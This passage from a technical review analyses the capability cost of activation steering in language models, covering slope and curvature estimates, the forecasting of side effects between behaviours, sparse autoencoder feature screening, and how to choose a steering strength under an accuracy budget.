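Adding a constant vector to a model's activations is equivalent to changing its biases. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Inference-Time Intervention* for their own method, which steers selected attention heads towards truthful answers. However many heads they steer, the total effect is one constant vector per layer, so they can add it to the model's biases and run the edited model without any steering code.

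The gradients also match, because by the chain rule a loss's gradient with respect to b is the sum of its gradients with respect to the activations at all positions. The slope of a task's loss along v is therefore the inner product of v with an ordinary weight gradient, so the theory of conflicting weight gradients applies directly. In the estimate for a whole text, g and H are the derivatives with respect to one vector added at all positions.

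An edit is equivalent to changing a bias only if it adds the same vector at every position and on every input. ASTRA meets neither condition, because it edits activations only at generated tokens and subtracts a different amount each time. The second-order estimate still works for such an edit if the developer computes the gradient at the edited positions and uses the actual change in each activation.

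The converse also fails, because most weight changes don't act as a constant shift. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes to a feed-forward network's weights with small changes to its input. To first order, the formulas for the resulting change in output match except for one term, which comes from changing the network's last matrix. An edit placed after the network can supply that term, but it generally has to vary with the input to imitate fine-tuning.

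*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error from replacing a weight change with a constant steering vector. As the size of the weight change increases from zero, it initially moves the activation in a direction that differs between inputs, so the method averages this direction over a sample. One source of error grows with the square of the size of the weight change, multiplied by a measure of curvature. Another grows with how much the direction varies over the sample. A steering vector is therefore a good substitute for a weight change only if the change is small and moves activations in a similar direction for most inputs.

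### If training balanced the tasks

Suppose that training minimised a weighted sum of task losses, w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …, and reached a minimum. The gradient of the sum is then zero for every trained parameter, including the bias. Taking the inner product with v gives:

w₁(g₁·v) + w₂(g₂·v) + … = 0

The weighted slopes along any steering vector sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, some are positive and some negative, so weak steering helps some tasks and hurts others. As α grows, the curvature term becomes larger than the slope term, so strong enough steering hurts every task if they all have positive curvature.

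Take three equally weighted tasks with invented slopes of +0.20, −0.05 and −0.15, and let each have a curvature of 0.1. The slopes sum to zero. Each entry for a given α is the estimated change in loss, so a negative number is an improvement:

| Task | Slope | α = −4 | α = −0.5 | α = 0.5 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | +0.20 | 0 | −0.0875 | +0.1125 | +1.6 |
| Arithmetic | −0.05 | +1.0 | +0.0375 | −0.0125 | +0.6 |
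| Safe answers | −0.15 | +1.4 | +0.0875 | −0.0625 | +0.2 |
| Average | 0 | +0.8 | +0.0125 | +0.0125 | +0.8 |

At α = 0.5, steering improves safe answers and slightly improves arithmetic, but worsens reading. At α = 4, all three tasks are worse than without steering, including the one the developer wanted to improve. On a single question, a rise of 1.6 in the loss would cut the probability of the correct answer to about a fifth of what it was.

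A task with a negative slope benefits overall only when α is below −2s/k, which is 1 for arithmetic and 3 for safe answers. The loss on safe answers is lowest at half that value, α = 1.5. Increasing α further does more damage to the other tasks and makes answers less safe.

Because of this cancellation, a benchmark that averages many tasks could barely change under weak steering while reading got much worse. If safe answers made up 1% of the training weight and had a slope of −0.15, the other tasks' slopes would only have to average about +0.0015 to cancel it. Reading could still have a slope of +0.20 if other tasks offset it.

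Real models meet the assumptions of this derivation only roughly. Developers train a chat model in stages with different data, so the last stage may have left earlier tasks unbalanced. For example, a vision-language model whose final training contained many pictures and few harmful requests may not have balanced reading against safety. Llama models also have no bias where v is added, so adding v in effect creates a bias that training never adjusted. However, other weights can produce a nearly constant shift and may have brought the tasks close to balance anyway.

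### Evidence on the balance

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved a related result for the total loss. Their idealised model computes next-token probabilities from an activation in a single linear step, and training has made those probabilities match the data perfectly. They build v as a difference of averages, from contexts with and without a target concept. Adding αv then multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)), after which the model rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the contexts with the concept, minus its average in those without. In a context where the true probabilities are p(z), the loss rises by:

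log Σ p(z)e^(αM(z)) − α Σ p(z)M(z) ≈ ½α² Var(M)

The terms proportional to α cancel, so the loss starts flat and rises as α². The variance is large when steering favours some plausible next tokens over others. For example, if two tokens each have probability 0.5 and M is +1 for one and −1 for the other, the variance is 1. At α = 0.5, the estimate is 0.125 and the true rise is 0.120. At α = 4, the estimate is 8 but the true rise is only 3.3, so the quadratic formula can greatly overstate the damage from strong steering.

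Taimeskhanov and colleagues then steered eleven language models towards concepts such as "evil" and "joy", and measured the loss on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the loss was U-shaped around α = 0. This supports the balance argument for total loss on general text, but it doesn't show whether steering can improve individual tasks. In the idealised model, training fits every context perfectly, so every slope is zero and no task can gain from steering. The balance argument allows nonzero slopes that cancel across contexts, which would also give a U-shaped total loss.

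Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, also derived damage that grows with the square of the steering strength, but without assuming anything about balance. They assume that steering towards one behaviour adds random noise to the scores of possible answers to an unrelated question. This noise tends to increase the total weight of the wrong answers, because each answer's weight is the exponential of its score, so a rise in score adds more weight than an equal fall removes. If two wrong answers each have a weight of 1, raising one score by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 increases their total weight from 2 to 2.26. Doubling both shifts increases the total from 2 to 3.09, which is about four times as large an increase.

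The desired behaviour improves roughly in proportion to α at first, so Wolf and colleagues conclude that weak steering gives the most improvement relative to the damage. They tested this on Llama 2 13B and its chat version with three MMLU subjects and a set of coding problems. Performance peaked near α = 0 and fell roughly quadratically on both sides. The weakest part of their argument is the assumption that the noise is random. If v consistently pushes the model towards wrong readings of a road sign, the loss on that task has a positive slope at α = 0, so even weak steering raises it.

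There is also evidence that single tasks can have sizeable slopes. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers, its loss on general web text rose from 2.16 to 2.41 in one set-up, but its MMLU score also rose, from 35.7 to 40.2. The balance argument predicts this combination of overall damage and improvement on one task when steering is moderate. However, LLaMA-7B was a weak model even in 2023, and Li and colleagues think MMLU benefited because its questions resemble those they used to find the directions.

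In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) obtained much larger gains by training the vectors. They added one to the residual stream after each layer, froze all the original weights, and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K rose from 66.0 to 87.2, matching the result of training every weight. Constant shifts could therefore still greatly improve performance on this task after the developer had finished training the model. Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format, because the reward required a boxed answer. Sinii and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their scores don't show whether performance on other tasks got worse.

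### Removal depends on the input

Removal is in effect addition with a different α for each input, equal to −(v·h). Substituting this into the estimate gives:

change in loss ≈ −(v·h)(g·v) + ½(v·h)²(vᵀHv)

The damage therefore depends on the size of the input activation's component along v, as well as on the angle between v and the task's gradient. Doubling this component doubles the slope term and quadruples the curvature term.

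A linear read-out makes this easy to see. Suppose a later layer recognises a letter by computing w·h, with w = (0.3, 0.954), and the developer removes v = (1, 0). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.3. For h = (4, 2), the read-out is 0.3 × 4 + 0.954 × 2 = 3.11. Removal turns h into (0, 2) and lowers the read-out to 1.91, a fall of 39%. Other inputs fare differently:

| Activation h | Component along v | Read-out before | Read-out after | Change |
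|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 4 | 3.11 | 1.91 | −39% |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 2.06 | 1.91 | −7% |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0% |
| (−4, 2) | −4 | 0.71 | 1.91 | +169% |

The cosine between v and w is the same in every row, and addition with α = −2 would lower each of these read-outs by 0.6. The effect of removal also depends on v·h, so a developer can't forecast the damage from the angle between the two directions alone and must measure v·h on the inputs that matter, such as photographs containing text.

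Removing v is also equivalent to editing the weights. Arditi and colleagues show that removing v at every layer and position has the same effect as replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − vvᵀW and treating any biases the same way. The balance argument applies here too, so if training reached a minimum, removing a small fraction of v would leave the weighted total loss unchanged to first order. But full removal is a much larger step, so the curvature term may dominate.

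Treating the read-out as linear is more reasonable near the output than in the middle of the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) relies on this assumption to explain why steering works best when the model's final output step can decode a concept directly from the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could recover five kinds of factual concept from layer 15, but the output step couldn't. Steering had no effect at that layer but worked at layer 22. When a capability can only be decoded by several further layers, there is no single vector w to compare with v.

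### Four predictions

The estimate and the balance argument lead to four predictions about the capability tax:

- The loss is uneven across tasks, and weak steering should improve some of them.
- The loss grows faster than linearly with steering strength. In the example, raising α from 0.5 to 4 multiplies the average loss by 64. The growth looks closer to linear for a task with a steep slope, and reading's loss rises only about 14-fold.
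- The loss depends on the affected task's sensitivity. At the same angle to v, a task whose loss responds strongly to the activation should suffer more than one whose loss hardly responds.
- The loss need not be symmetric. Reversing the sign of α reverses the slope term but leaves the curvature term alone, so a task can suffer badly from steering in one direction and little in the other.

The symmetry prediction is the easiest to check. The balance argument predicts a roughly symmetric U shape for the total loss and lopsided curves for individual tasks. If every task's curve were symmetric with its minimum at α = 0, the tasks would not be pulling in opposite directions, and the perfectly trained model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues would fit better. If the total loss instead fell steadily as steering began, training would not have balanced the tasks along v.

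Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the loss eventually stops growing faster than linearly and levels off at very large α, because transformers rescale activations before using them. Once αv is much longer than the original activation, rescaling leaves little except the direction of v, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly found that steering changed the log-odds of the steered behaviour in proportion to α only up to a point, which varied between data sets. Beyond that point, the models' choices moved towards chance. Test scores also have a floor, so as steering goes from weak to very strong, they should fall at an increasing rate and then level off.

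### Where the analogy with training fails

The comparison with multi-task training is less exact than the estimate itself, mainly because weights trained together can adapt to each other. Suppose a later layer computes w·h + c, with the same w as before. Adding 2v raises the result by 0.6 on every input. During training, the model could cancel this shift by lowering c by 0.6. A frozen model can't make that correction, so the shift passes to every later layer. Multi-task results in which the tasks coexist may therefore understate the damage from steering.

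Wolf and colleagues show that one step of preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, is equivalent to steering with the learning rate as the strength. They still expect fine-tuning as a whole to preserve helpfulness better, because its steps can take several behaviours into account.

The estimate can also be wrong for large edits because later layers are non-linear. The slope and curvature describe the loss near the original activation, and a large edit can move the activation to a region where both have different values. Values of s and k fitted at α = 0.1 are therefore not guaranteed to hold at α = 4. Azizi and colleagues restrict their formal bounds to α = 1, although they also steer at higher strengths.

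The estimate also covers a single prediction, but a chat model writes long answers in which each prediction depends on the tokens it has already generated. Azizi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models at α = 3. The gap between the two models' probabilities roughly doubled over an answer on Qwen2.5-7B, and grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens at one layer of Mistral-7B. A loss measured on the first token, or on the single letter that answers a multiple-choice question, can therefore understate the damage to a worked solution or a detailed description of a picture.

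## Forecasting side effects from the unsteered model

The slope and curvature estimate covers one steering vector and one task at a time, and the simplest way to compute it involves running the steered model. A developer with many candidate vectors would rather know which side effects to expect before testing, so they can focus the tests on those.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changes the others, then tested how well they could predict those changes from the unsteered model.

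### Measuring how behaviours affect each other

The behaviours include thoroughness, using analogies, writing unit tests and refusing borderline requests. For each one, Ong and colleagues computed a direction from about 50 pairs of prompts, using the usual difference of averages. They added it at one middle layer, at every token position, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 96 test prompts included vague requests, coding problems and angry messages to customer support, because a behaviour such as empathy can only change on prompts where it is relevant.

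The model answered each prompt 20 times, four times at each of five steering strengths. Across 67 directions, this produced about 128,000 answers per model. A separate language model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

For each steered behaviour i, affected behaviour j and prompt p, they fitted a straight line to the ratings s as the strength α increased:

β_ijp = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

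M_ij = average of β_ijp over all prompts

Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

The sums run over the 20 answers, and ᾱ is the average strength. Multiplying an entry of the cross-effect matrix M by w_i, the width of the range of strengths used for behaviour i, gives Δ, the total change in rating across that range. For example, if the strengths are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the average ratings on one prompt are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, the slope for that prompt is 10. If the ratings on a second prompt don't change, its slope is 0, so the entry of M is the average of the two slopes, 5, and Δ is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points.

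The ranges covered only strengths at which the text stayed coherent, so the matrix describes moderate steering. Ong and colleagues also excluded directions that did not reliably change their target behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 steered behaviours in the three models.

After correction for the number of tests, 33% of the pairs on Gemma-3-4B showed a significant side effect, as did 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points in a small check. The largest effect on Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point increase in initiative when the model was steered towards clear explanations of policy.

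One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Steering tends to make answers either more elaborate, with more examples, suggestions and background, or more terse. Overlap between the rating questions probably doesn't cause this pattern, since the leading pattern in ratings of unsteered answers explains only about 9 to 10% of their variance. The pattern isn't enough to forecast side effects, because 43 to 50% of the individual significant effects lie mostly outside it.

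A shift towards terseness could also affect capabilities. In Cai and colleagues' safety training experiments, some wrong arithmetic answers came from a model that had stopped writing out its working. Ong and colleagues did not test arithmetic, so this link is a guess.

### Why cosine similarity fails

Before steering a model, researchers often compute the cosine between the new vector and another direction, such as the one for refusal. They assume that if the two are nearly perpendicular, steering along one won't affect the behaviour associated with the other.

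The matrix contradicts this assumption in several ways. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Across the three models, 18 to 26% of pairs with significant effects in both directions had opposite signs like these (39, 95 and 53 pairs). When Ong and colleagues split the prompts into random halves, both halves reproduced the original signs for at least 95% of these pairs.

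Cosine similarity can't predict such a pair, because it is symmetric:

cos(v_i, v_j) = cos(v_j, v_i)

Any rule that uses only the cosine makes the same forecast for both effects, so it gets one of the signs wrong. Every other symmetric measure of similarity has the same limitation.

The slope formula has no such symmetry. To first order, steering behaviour i changes the score for behaviour j at the rate g_j · v_i, where g_j is the gradient of that score, while steering j changes the score for i at the rate g_i · v_j. The two products share no vectors, so their signs can differ.

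Cosine predicts the effects poorly even though most mutually significant pairs agree in sign, so opposite signs are only part of the problem. For behaviours left out of the fit, cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several modified versions reached 23%. The best version varied by model, so a developer would have to measure the matrix before knowing which to use.

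The check against the refusal direction did no better. On all three models, its correlation with the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative, and the confidence intervals exclude correlations above 0.19. A low cosine with the refusal direction is therefore not evidence that a vector leaves refusals unchanged.

Cosine may help predict the sign of a side effect, since Raj found that it had a correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect of one behaviour's vector on another, but only 0.04 when signs were ignored. It can also work better among closely related directions. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) steered a speech model towards different emotions. The direction for anger had a cosine of 0.65 with a second anger direction built from other speakers, and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. Steering towards emotions with such close neighbours tended to miss the intended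 emotion, while the direction for sadness was well separated from the rest. So a high cosine may be a sign of interference, although a low one doesn't rule it out.

### Propagating the edit and reading it with a probe

As an alternative, Ong and colleagues propose giving each behaviour two vectors, one for causing it and one for recognising it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives a reason to keep the two separate. Two almost perfect detectors had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, and the cosine between a detector and a steering direction did not predict how well steering would work.

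The method has four steps:

1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary prompts. Record its activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge rate the answers.
2. For each behaviour j, fit a linear probe r_j, a vector whose inner product with the later activation predicts the rating.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The fit uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.
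4. Pass the steering vector through W and read the result with each probe:

M̂_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

Steering is predicted to strengthen behaviour j if the value is positive and weaken it if the value is negative. Fitting used between 1,288 and 2,039 answers per model, roughly a hundredth of the number needed for the full matrix.

A two-dimensional example shows what each part contributes. Let v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), with probes r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Suppose the layers in between leave the first entry unchanged and double the second, so W v_B = (0.6, 1.6).

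| Effect | Cosine | Probe without W | Probe with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering A, effect on B | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Steering B, effect on A | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The cosine is the same in both rows, but the probes allow the two forecasts to differ. W changes the sign of the second forecast because the later layers amplify the entry that counts against A.

The main assumption is that a steering edit passes through the layers like an ordinary difference between two activations. This is most doubtful for edits that create activations unlike those normal text produces. Even on unsteered text, W explained 88% and 92% of the variance in new activations on the Gemma models but only 52% on Qwen.

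### How accurate the forecasts are

To test the method, Ong and colleagues held out each steered behaviour in turn, forecast its effects on the others and compared the predicted order of those effects with the measured order. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders match and 0 means they are unrelated. It covers only the 37 to 46 affected behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably in unsteered answers.

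| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the real steered change | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

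Propagation ranks the effects clearly better than cosine does, but it is still far from the limit. Its scores are also somewhat higher than a developer starting from nothing could expect, because Ong and colleagues chose the ridge penalty using the measured side effects of the other behaviours. With a penalty fixed in advance, the correlations on the two Gemma models fall to 0.27 and 0.33. On Gemma-3-12B, the correlation is then slightly worse than using the probe without W.

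In the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, propagation forecast the right sign 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth, and the difference between the methods was too small to be statistically clear. Propagation has a firmer advantage in coverage, because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, while cosine also needs a working steering direction for that behaviour.

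The forecast also misses most large effects. The tenth of cases it flagged contained only 19%, 23% and 18% of the largest tenth of measured effects, although it predicted the sign correctly for at least 90% of those it caught. Flagging half of all cases would catch 62 to 69% of the largest effects. A developer can use a flag to decide what to test, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a behaviour is safe.

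Most of the error comes from the probes. When Ong and colleagues ran the edit and gave the probes the real change in activations, the correlation was 0.06 and 0.12 higher than the fixed-penalty forecast on the Gemma models and no higher on Qwen. When they instead refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlation reached 0.65 to 0.70 for steered behaviours left out of the fit. The later activations evidently contain much of the needed information, but probes trained on ordinary answers don't detect it.

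The ratings are another weak point. A second language model ranked the answers very similarly (correlation 0.93), but a human rater, one of the authors, met the preset standard of agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

### Predicting the size of the damage

The size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour it affects, and some behaviours change under almost any steering. The affected behaviour alone explained 45%, 34% and 49% of the variance in size on the three models, while the steered behaviour alone explained 8%, 15% and 5%.

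This makes a simple forecast possible. Ong and colleagues ranked the affected behaviours by their average change under other vectors. For each new vector, 42 to 54% of the top five behaviours were among those it changed most, compared with 25 to 34% when the forecast used propagation. The method needs earlier measurements on the same model, but a developer who tests several vectors will collect these anyway. The abilities that earlier vectors damaged most are good ones to test first on a new vector.

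The length of Wv is a useful guide to a vector's total side effects. Ranking vectors by this length matched their ranking by total side effects with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Differences in steering strength explained part of the match, and controlling for them lowered the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56. The 0.27 could be due to chance.

FishBack, the method of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, estimates the total change in the model's next-token probabilities from the variance part of the curvature, which Azizi and colleagues also derived. On GPT-2 Small, most of this curvature lay in the equivalent of 2 to 17% of the dimensions, depending on the layer. Because the variance part is never negative, a developer can't use the estimate to predict whether a given task will improve or get worse. Wang and colleagues tested the method on only three changes of verb form, such as "run" to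 "runs".

Nguyen and colleagues use a score that needs no derivatives:

score = δᵀΣδ

Here δ is the planned edit, and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations h from ordinary text. If the average squared component of those activations is 100 along one eigenvector of Σ and 1 along another, an edit of length 2 scores 400 along the first and 4 along the second. The idea is that an edit does more damage along directions the model uses heavily.

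On Qwen2.5-14B, this score had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks, making it the forecast most directly tied to capability loss. However, stronger steering raises the score and usually lowers accuracy, so strength alone could explain much of the correlation. A harder test would be to use the score to rank different vectors of the same length by how much they lower accuracy.

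### Screening sparse autoencoder features

Some developers steer with directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of a difference of averages. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and many are easier to interpret than the activation's original entries. Duan asked whether simple statistics could identify the features that steer with few side effects before anyone uses them.

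The study took 300 features in each of four settings: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an existing autoencoder. Duan added one unit of a feature's direction at the last token of short passages from Wikipedia and computed two measures:

stability = average of |cos(d_x, d̄)|

collateral = N / E

The vector d_x is the change in the next-token scores in passage x, and d̄ is its average over passages. A stability of 1 means that the edit always changes the scores along the same line. N is the average number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, and E is the average length of d_x. An edit with an N of 12 and an E of 3 has a collateral of 4.

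The predictors describe the steered feature alone. They include how close its direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary (its crowding), which other features tend to be active with it, and how much its direction would shift the next-token scores if fed straight to the output step. A regression on these statistics predicted the ranking of features by N with correlations of 0.56 on GPT-2, 0.61 on Pythia, 0.38 on Gemma and 0.63 on Llama.

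The most predictive statistic depended on the model. Crowding predicted N best on GPT-2 (a correlation of 0.47), and the direct shift in next-token scores predicted it best on Pythia (0.39) and Llama (0.46). On Gemma, the strongest reported correlation was between stability and the length of the vector that detects the feature (0.35).

Duan then used the regression to choose features it had not seen, and steered with the 25 to 32 that it ranked cleanest and the same number that it ranked messiest. The results on new passages were:

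| Setting | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Screening improved both stability and collateral on GPT-2, only stability on Pythia, and only collateral on Gemma and Llama. The other differences were not significant. Screening reduced collateral by about a quarter on Llama but by only 4% on Gemma.

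The benefit was also fragile. On GPT-2, the difference in collateral disappeared when Duan doubled the steering strength. On Llama, neither difference remained significant with the same predictors and a dictionary four times as large. A developer would therefore have to refit and recheck the screen for each model and dictionary.

An intervention with low collateral can still substantially reduce capabilities, because the collateral count gives every later feature equal weight, whether or not a task such as arithmetic depends on it.

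### Asymmetry, sensitivity and perception

The slope and curvature estimate predicts an asymmetry between positive and negative α for a single vector. The opposite-signed pairs are a different asymmetry, which arises from swapping the steered and affected behaviours.

Ong and colleagues steered in both directions, so their data bear on that prediction. A straight line fitted most of their ratings well. They detected curvature in 12 to 23% of cases, where chance would give 5%, and allowing for it usually improved the fit only a little. At moderate strengths, then, reversing the steering roughly reversed the side effect, as expected when the slope term dominates. Their data are ratings of behaviour rather than losses on a task, so *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) comes closer to the capability tax. On Gemma-2-2B, steering weakly towards some concepts raised the MMLU score, and reversing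 the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Duan's results can't test the prediction because Duan steered only in the positive direction.

The prediction about sensitivity has more support, since the affected behaviour explained far more of the effect size than the steered behaviour did. Some of this may come from the rating scale, because a behaviour that already scores close to 1 or 4 has little room to move further in that direction. Duan's results don't test this prediction, because the predictors include no information about the affected features.

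Neither study measured perception. All the prompts were text, and the 67 behaviours mostly describe how the model answers rather than whether it is correct. To forecast damage to a model's ability to read road signs, a developer would need photographs of signs, graded answers from the unsteered model, and a probe and a matrix W fitted to the activations from those images. Neither study shows whether a linear probe could track reading accuracy well enough to make this forecast.

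## Setting the strength: how the loss grows

A forecast helps a developer decide what to test, but the developer still has to choose a steering strength. In Raj's approach, the developer first sets the largest acceptable capability loss, then steers as strongly as that limit allows.

### Choosing a strength under a budget

Raj tried this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with seven behaviours. They include refusal, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and accepting correction. Each behaviour's examples were in three separate sets, for building the vector, choosing the settings and running the final test. The procedure has four steps:

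1. Choose the layer using behaviour alone. Raj added the vector at every layer with α = −1 and α = +1 and found the layer where the two differed most. He then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer and its neighbours, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions.
2. Choose the strength at that layer. Three benchmarks are protected: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text). Among the strengths that stay within the budget on all three, keep the one that changes the behaviour most.
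3. Freeze the layer and the strength.
4. Test the frozen edit on new examples of the behaviour and new benchmark questions. A failure doesn't lead to a new choice.

The budget for lost accuracy was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. It applies to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, which makes it stricter than a limit on the measured loss. Suppose an edit changes 60 of 1,500 MMLU answers, 30 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The measured loss is zero, but the lower end of the interval is about −1.01 points, so the edit narrowly fails a 1-point budget.

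Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 cases for each budget. An edit survives if it still changes the behaviour and stays within the budget on the new data.

| Budget | Cases with a usable strength | Survived the final test | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The main problem on new examples was capability loss, especially under the tightest budget. Of the 24 edits chosen under that budget, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within it. Behavioural gain is the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, when the model chooses between two answers. Averaged across all the edits, this gain was 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on new data.

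Some of the edits outside the 37.5% may lower the score by a point or less. The procedure picks the strongest edit that fits the limit, so its choices tend to lie close to it, and chance differences in a new set of questions can push them over it. Raj also warns that wide confidence intervals may explain some of the failures. These intervals are wider on small benchmarks. On MM-Vet, the 218-question vision benchmark from the opening case, an edit that changed 4% of the answers with no net loss would put the interval's lower bound near −2.7 points.

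The results also don't establish a strength that is safe in general. With a 3-point budget, 12 of 14 edits survived on Qwen but only 8 of 14 on Mistral. The benchmark that limited the strength was often MMLU on Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag on the other models.

### What the budget did not protect

Raj then evaluated the edits chosen under the 3-point budget on two tests not used to select them. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose by 6.63% on Wikipedia text, equivalent to a loss increase of about 0.064.

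The GSM8K figure is imprecise. Raj used only 64 questions, so each one is worth about 1.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a decrease that the confidence interval supported. All the conditions used the same 64 questions, so averaging over them doesn't remove the error from that choice of questions. A real average loss is still likely, and it would be well above the loss the developer had agreed to on the protected tests.

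Stronger edits tended to do more damage. The rank correlation with relative strength was 0.82 for the loss on Wikipedia text and 0.57 for the fall in GSM8K accuracy. Those correlations pool different models, layers and vectors, so they don't show how the damage grows as any one edit gets stronger.

A language model rated how strongly each free-form answer refused, from 0 to 4. The average was 2.62 without steering, 2.25 when Raj steered against refusal and 2.51 when he steered towards it. A safety edit could therefore pass the budget without making the model refuse more in ordinary use. Steering against refusal also stopped Llama 3.1 from finishing 7 of its 24 answers within 4,096 tokens, a failure that multiple-choice tests can't detect.

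### Random vectors and cosines

To check whether the behavioural gains depended on the learned directions, Raj compared the 109 distinct edits with three kinds of control:

- random vectors of the same length
- vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled
- random vectors scaled to disturb next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did

The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while the controls averaged between −0.011 and 0.014, depending on the model. Disturbing the output is therefore not enough to produce the behaviour. But these comparisons measured only behaviour, so they do not show how much of the capability loss a random vector of the same length would have caused.

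The cosine between two vectors doesn't help much with setting the strength either. Raj made 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour changed another, all at a relative strength of 0.20. The cosine correlated weakly with the signed effect (0.290) and hardly at all with the effect's size (0.042).

Depth mattered more, with an average side effect of about 0.036 at 42% of the way through the model and at most 0.016 at the other six depths. In the three 32-layer models, that peak is at layer 13, which the procedure chose in 15 of 21 cases. Choosing the layer by behaviour alone may therefore favour the layer where steering has the largest side effects. These side effects were measured only between behaviours, so a developer would have to check whether effects on arithmetic or reading follow the same pattern.

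### Activations outside the normal range

A common explanation for damage from strong steering is that it produces activations unlike any that the later layers processed in training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that normal activations lie close to a low-dimensional region, called a manifold, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from there. The average reliability, or validity, at steering strength m is:

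D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation comes closest to the region, while L and p control how quickly validity falls. Xu and colleagues then separate preference, the model's leaning towards the steered concept, from utility, its ability to give a coherent answer to the task:

log-odds of utility = βD(m) + b

log-odds of preference = (am + c)D(m) + d

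Steering pushes preference directly through the term am, but affects utility only through the loss of validity. In this example, L = 4, p = 1, β = 4, a = 2 and the other constants are zero:

| Strength m | Validity D | Utility log-odds | Preference log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

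Utility falls slowly when the intervention strength is near zero, then faster, then levels off. Preference peaks at m = 2, because beyond that point the loss of validity outweighs the gain from a stronger intervention.

Curves of this form explained at least 96% of the variance in utility on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also fitted the measurements when Xu and colleagues scaled a fine-tuning update instead of a steering vector.

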